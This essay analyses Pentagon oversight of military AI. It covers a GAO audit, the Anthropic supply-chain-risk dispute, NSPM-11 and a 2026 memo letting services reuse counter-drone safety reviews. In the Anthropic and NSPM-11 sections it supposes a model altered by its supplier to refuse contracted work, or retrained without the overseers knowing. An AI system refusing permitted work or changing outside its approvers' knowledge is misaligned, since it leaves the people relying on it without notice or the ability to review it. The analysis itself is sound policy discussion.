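On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published an audit of how Pentagon teams follow the department's principles for responsible AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story on KJZZ's site, describes a survey of ten officials working on ten AI projects, from target recognition to surveillance analysis. The department has more than 300 AI projects.

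Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first figure is not necessarily bad news, because a team that has found no risks may not have looked for any. The third is more worrying. The directive makes monitoring a condition of fielding for weapons that go through senior review, and every service has to watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. An official who does not know whether monitoring will take place can hardly promise that somebody will notice when a weapon's use no longer matches what reviewers approved.

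The audit is weak evidence about Directive 3000.09. It tested compliance with a 2021 memo whose principles are not binding rules. Several of the projects were at an early stage, and only some were weapons. The audit covered ten of more than 300 projects, so it cannot show how common the problems are.

The division that helps teach these principles was authorised to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts by February 2026. GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the shortage and define the oversight office's responsibilities and meeting schedule more clearly. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth argued in January that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Even if he is right, a faster approval process needs more people who can recognise a dangerous change quickly.

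### May a supplier limit the uses?

The government has so far decided which uses to approve, but in February 2026 a dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised the question of whether a supplier may rule some out. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

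Anthropic's limit was stricter than US policy. Under Directive 3000.09, three officials could approve a fully autonomous weapon that runs on Claude, but Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude such weapons.

When Anthropic refused to give way, Trump and Hegseth accused it of endangering national security, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. The company challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law, two to one.

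myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an AP report, quotes the majority's main reason. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might alter the model to stop it doing work the contract allowed. They did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant to the risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

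The lorry-mounted gun illustrates the Pentagon's concern. If its automatic mode depended on a supplier's model, and the supplier had set the model to refuse, the crew would discover this as thirty drones arrived. There is also a democratic argument, that elected leaders answer to voters for how the country fights and a company's managers do not. If the few companies able to build the best models all wrote the same restriction into their contracts, they would in effect be setting military policy.

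Anthropic has a good argument too. A company does not normally have to sell a product for every legal purpose, and a restriction in the contract is visible before anyone depends on the product. The Pentagon can refuse those terms and buy elsewhere. A manufacturer may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. The department's own AI principles, which the directive repeats, require AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses, and "all lawful purposes" is not a well-defined use. The Pentagon could reply that it defines the uses later, when it reviews each weapon, and that defining them is its job, not the supplier's.

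The appeals court decided that the Pentagon may treat the restrictions as a security risk under one law. It did not settle the larger question of whether companies must accept every lawful use. The Pentagon's case is strongest against a restriction that a supplier could add or tighten after the military has come to rely on the system, and weakest against one that both sides agreed to in advance.

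NSPM-11 now applies the Pentagon's position to future contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring read this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower, since it refers to a company's "capability" to interfere, and a contract term limiting use is not the same as a hidden off switch. But a company could ask a court to enforce the term, which might have the same effect.

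The ban on secret changes deserves support whatever one thinks of the rest. Suppliers update AI models often, and a change to a weapon's algorithms is one of five changes that can require new approval. If a supplier retrained the model in an approved weapon without telling anyone, the weapon could no longer be covered by its approval, and the officials responsible for it would have no reason to review it.

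## The Pentagon's 2026 counter-drone memo: reusing earlier approvals

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a five-page memo telling the Pentagon to approve counter-drone weapons faster. Unauthorised drones had been appearing over American bases more often, and he thought paperwork was keeping equipment from the troops who had to deal with them. He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would no longer hold up protection against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

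A faster legal review can get a weapon to a base sooner, but it does not give the crew more time to judge a target. A small drone seen 2 km away arrives in under a minute, whether lawyers spent ten days reviewing the weapon or a year.

### What Hegseth ordered

The table is based on the Pentagon's press release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, and on ExecutiveGov's summary of the memo. The task force in the table is Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which Hegseth created in August 2025 to coordinate counter-drone work.

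| Situation | What officials must do |
|---|---|
| A weapon needs a legal review | Generally finish it within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and share it with the other services |
| A service has already completed a safety review | Not repeat it if the system, configuration and use case are the same, unless a "material change" has created a new risk |
| Another service or federal agency has cleared a component, use case or test result | Use its documents to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat |
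| Tests point to a low or manageable risk, but the paperwork is incomplete | Give an interim, conditional or time-limited approval |
| An official refuses a request | Sign an explanation and send it to the task force |
| Nobody has answered after 30 days | The person who asked notifies Hegseth's office |

Some of these rules are less strict than they look. The lawyers' ten days begin only when they have the necessary information, so they can presumably insist on seeing the right test results first. Silence for 30 days does not count as approval. "Reciprocity", the principle of using other agencies' clearances, requires officials to use the documents but seems to let them reach a different decision.

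The rule on explaining refusals may have more effect. It is sensible, because a commander who knows the reason for a refusal can fix the problem. But under the release, officials do not have to justify approvals in the same way, so a busy official might find it easier to approve a doubtful case than to refuse it.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the copy tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections concern the lawyers' role. The September text had a deputy general counsel coordinate legal help, while the new one routes finished legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. It also drops a line about a "fielding review" that the deputy would have helped to coordinate. The deletion may just remove a reference to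 the wrong office, or it may mean that the fielding review itself has gone, which would leave one check fewer.

### What stays the same

The memo does not change the rules on using these weapons, including section 130i of title 10, the statute on protecting military sites from drones. Under the text on GovInfo, the Pentagon may normally keep communications it intercepts for no more than 180 days.

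The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) describes separate guidance from December 2025 in its fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. That guidance replaced about ten older memos and gave commanders discretion to defend the airspace over their bases. So the September memo can help a base get an interceptor within weeks, but the commander's authority to fire it comes from elsewhere. When Hegseth founded the task force, The War Zone's *New Pentagon Task Force Aims To Accelerate Drone Defense* pointed out that a memo could not remove many of the obstacles to using such weapons, especially inside the United States, and that still seems right.

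Hegseth also wrote that he was not repealing existing rules and would not neglect the law or safety, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, so Directive 3000.09 presumably still applies.

### "Same use case" and "material change"

A weapons safety review covers the ways a weapon could hurt people it was not aimed at, for instance if an interceptor that misses its target falls outside the range. Under the memo, a service may repeat this review if the system, configuration or use case differs, or if all three are the same but a material change creates a new risk. The release does not define any of these terms.

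"Use case" could be broad or narrow. If the approval describes the use as "defending bases against small drones", it covers almost any American base. If it describes the use as "a desert base, one drone at a time, with an operator approving each shot", almost any move is a new use case. Whoever writes the description largely decides how widely the approval applies, as with the concept of use in an Article 36 review.

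The exception for a material change suggests that the broad meaning is closer to what Hegseth intended. If the system, its configuration and its use case all stay the same, what can still change is mostly the surroundings, the enemy and the crew. If "use case" already covered all of those, the exception would be almost redundant. This is an inference from one sentence, though, and people who draft memos sometimes repeat themselves.

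"New risk" is also ambiguous when an existing risk grows. The imaginary gun that moved from the open sea to a busy strait could hit a harmless object in either place, but it would do so a hundred times as often in the strait. Read literally, the term excludes this increase because the risk already existed. The sensible reading counts a risk as new if it is too large for the first reviewer to have accepted, but the wording does not require this.

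The rule is also circular. Somebody has to examine a change to find out whether it creates a new risk, and that examination is a good part of a safety review. The rule works only if somebody does a short check before deciding that no review is necessary.

### One interceptor in three new situations

Suppose the army has a small guided missile that destroys drones by flying into them. Reviewers approved it after tests on a desert range, where it faced one drone at a time and an operator authorized each shot. The army now wants to do three more things with it.

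| Change | Same configuration? | Same use case? |
|---|---|---|
| From the desert range to a base beside a civil airport | Yes, unless the base connects it to different radars or software | Depends on whether the place is part of the use case |
| From one drone to a swarm | Yes, unless engineers change the software | Depends on whether the number of targets is part of it |
| From operator approval to automatic fire | Depends on whether the firing mode is part of the configuration | Arguably yes, since it still defends a base against drones |

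#### Beside a civil airport

If the army connects the interceptor to the base's own radar, the configuration is new, and the memo does not stop the army from repeating the safety review. If the equipment is unchanged, whether the army can repeat the review is a matter of judgment. But the risk of hitting an airliner would very likely count as new, because an empty range has no airliners.

The desert tests would not settle the matter even if the missile behaved identically in both places. Suppose its camera viewed 300 harmless objects on the range and never mistook one for a drone. A camera that wrongly selects 1 per cent of harmless objects would still pass this test about one time in 20, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. The true error rate might be far lower, but this test cannot show that. A rate of 1 per cent would mean one mistake every 100 days on the range, where the camera sees one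 harmless object a day, but three mistakes a day for the operator to catch beside the airport, where it sees 300.

The interim approval rule requires tests that indicate a low or manageable risk, but neither the release nor ExecutiveGov's summary specifies that the tests must take place in conditions like those where the weapon will be used.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides a separate, civilian check. Under an agreement that five departments announced on 9 November, it will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it sees a need, according to Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*. The agencies did not publish the agreement. Hegseth said when it was announced that the Pentagon had shown on the southern border that it could deploy defences such as lasers "rapidly and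 safely alongside civilian aviation". Even if that is true, safe use of lasers does not show that missiles are safe near airports, because a missile can fall on a runway.

The army might not choose a missile for this base. Defense.info's *Protecting Homeland Bases from Drones* reports that the counter-drone exercise Falcon Peak used nets and signal interference instead of guns and missiles.

#### Against a swarm

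The interceptor and its software may be the same whether one drone arrives or twenty. A broad use case, such as defending a base against drones, would cover both attacks, so the memo would block a second safety review unless the swarm of twenty creates a new risk.

Suppose each interceptor has a 5 per cent chance of losing its target and coming down somewhere unplanned. If the failures are independent, twenty shots have a 64 per cent chance of at least one. A strict reader could call this the old risk taken twenty times. However, an interceptor might also chase another interceptor, which cannot happen when only one is in the air. That risk is new on any reading and is a good reason for a fresh review.

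Reciprocity is less clear, because ExecutiveGov's summary ties the reuse of documents to commanders "facing the same threat". A base near an airport may face the same threat as the desert base, but a base that expects swarms arguably does not.

A reviewer in 2026 should be able to foresee a swarm. Vincent's November report mentions recent incursions that reportedly involved coordinated swarms. The task force was also seeking intelligence agencies' input on real-world threats, according to Vincent's *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input on real-world threat* (2026). It would be better to test against several drones before the first approval.

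#### With automatic fire

An operator facing twenty drones at once has only a second or two for each, so the army will probably want its weapons to fire automatically as soon as it expects swarms.

If automatic fire needs new software, the configuration has changed, and the memo does not prevent another safety review. If the switch was there from the start and reviewers examined both positions, nothing has changed, and a repeat review would be a waste. The case is harder if the switch was always there but reviewers never considered the automatic position, because the manufacturer could say that the hardware and software are the same. ExecutiveGov's line on safety reviews mentions only the same system and use case, so anyone relying on it might not check whether the configuration has changed.

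Switching a system from operator-approved to automatic fire should still require a new review. The first reviewers probably counted the operator as a safeguard against shooting at the wrong object, and removing that safeguard is a highly material change. The new review matters more because Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised automatic defence of a base against drones from senior approval. A service would still have to test the automatic mode and review its legality, but another service's legal review of operator-approved shots would be of limited help.

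### The case for speed

Supporters of the memo can point to real approval delays and drone threats. Hegseth complained that approvals got stuck in a series of slow, disconnected steps. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found more than 20 Pentagon documents on using counter-drone equipment in the United States and its territories, some of which contradicted one another. The task force's spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, told Vincent that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

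Defense Daily's *Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use In The Homeland, Expands JIATF’s Roles* describes less duplication as one of the memo's aims. If four services each spend three months reviewing the same interceptor, one after another, the last gets it after a year, whereas all four could have it after three months if the other three accepted the first review. A second review will often find nothing new when the question and the evidence are the same.

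Waiting also carries risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t wait for a disaster to develop strong US counter-drone capabilities* argues that cheap drones leave Americans and their infrastructure exposed, but notes that hobbyists flew many of the drones in the New Jersey scare of late 2024. *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2025), from the American research institute FPRI, likewise reports that hobbyists stray into restricted airspace quite often, though some cases involve foreign actors. A drone over a base is therefore a weaker sign of an attack in New Jersey than in Iraq, and the harm from delay depends on how many of these flights are hostile.

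### The case against reusing approvals

The main objection is that evidence gathered in one setting may not hold in another. An official quoted by Defense.info said the military had a responsibility to tell the FAA what it was fielding, along with any other civilian agency that a new system might affect. The rule against relying on a foreign seller's weapons review does not stop agencies of one government from accepting each other's approvals, but evidence from a desert base may not hold at a base near an airport, even if the same government owns both.

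Reuse can also spread mistakes, because every base that accepts a review inherits any fault the reviewer missed. Ten approvals may rest on one person's opinion. The Army had a similar problem in 2003, when two Patriot batteries with the same software seemed to confirm each other's false detection of a missile. Nothing suggests that a mistake has spread this way under the new memo, which is only about two months old.

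These objections apply to some kinds of evidence much more than others. Results on whether the warhead explodes when someone drops it in a warehouse should hold at almost any base, so reusing them saves time at little risk. But what the camera mistakes for a drone may be different ten miles away, so that needs new tests wherever the traffic, the number of targets or the operator's role changes.

The task force is well placed to make this distinction because Hegseth wants it to keep the technical data and common hazard assessments for all these safety reviews. But it is also supposed to remove delays, so it may be inclined to find that two cases match, and an outside check would help. The inspector general had planned to examine how the services carried out the task force's policies on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. In June, before Hegseth signed the memo, that project became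 DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026), whose title suggests it concerns how well the systems work together.

Interim approvals could make the memo safer than its critics fear. To gather evidence from the airport itself, the army could put the interceptor beside it for 90 days with automatic fire disabled and record every object the camera selects, including those the operator rejects. For this to work, the approval has to actually end after 90 days unless somebody has looked at the results.
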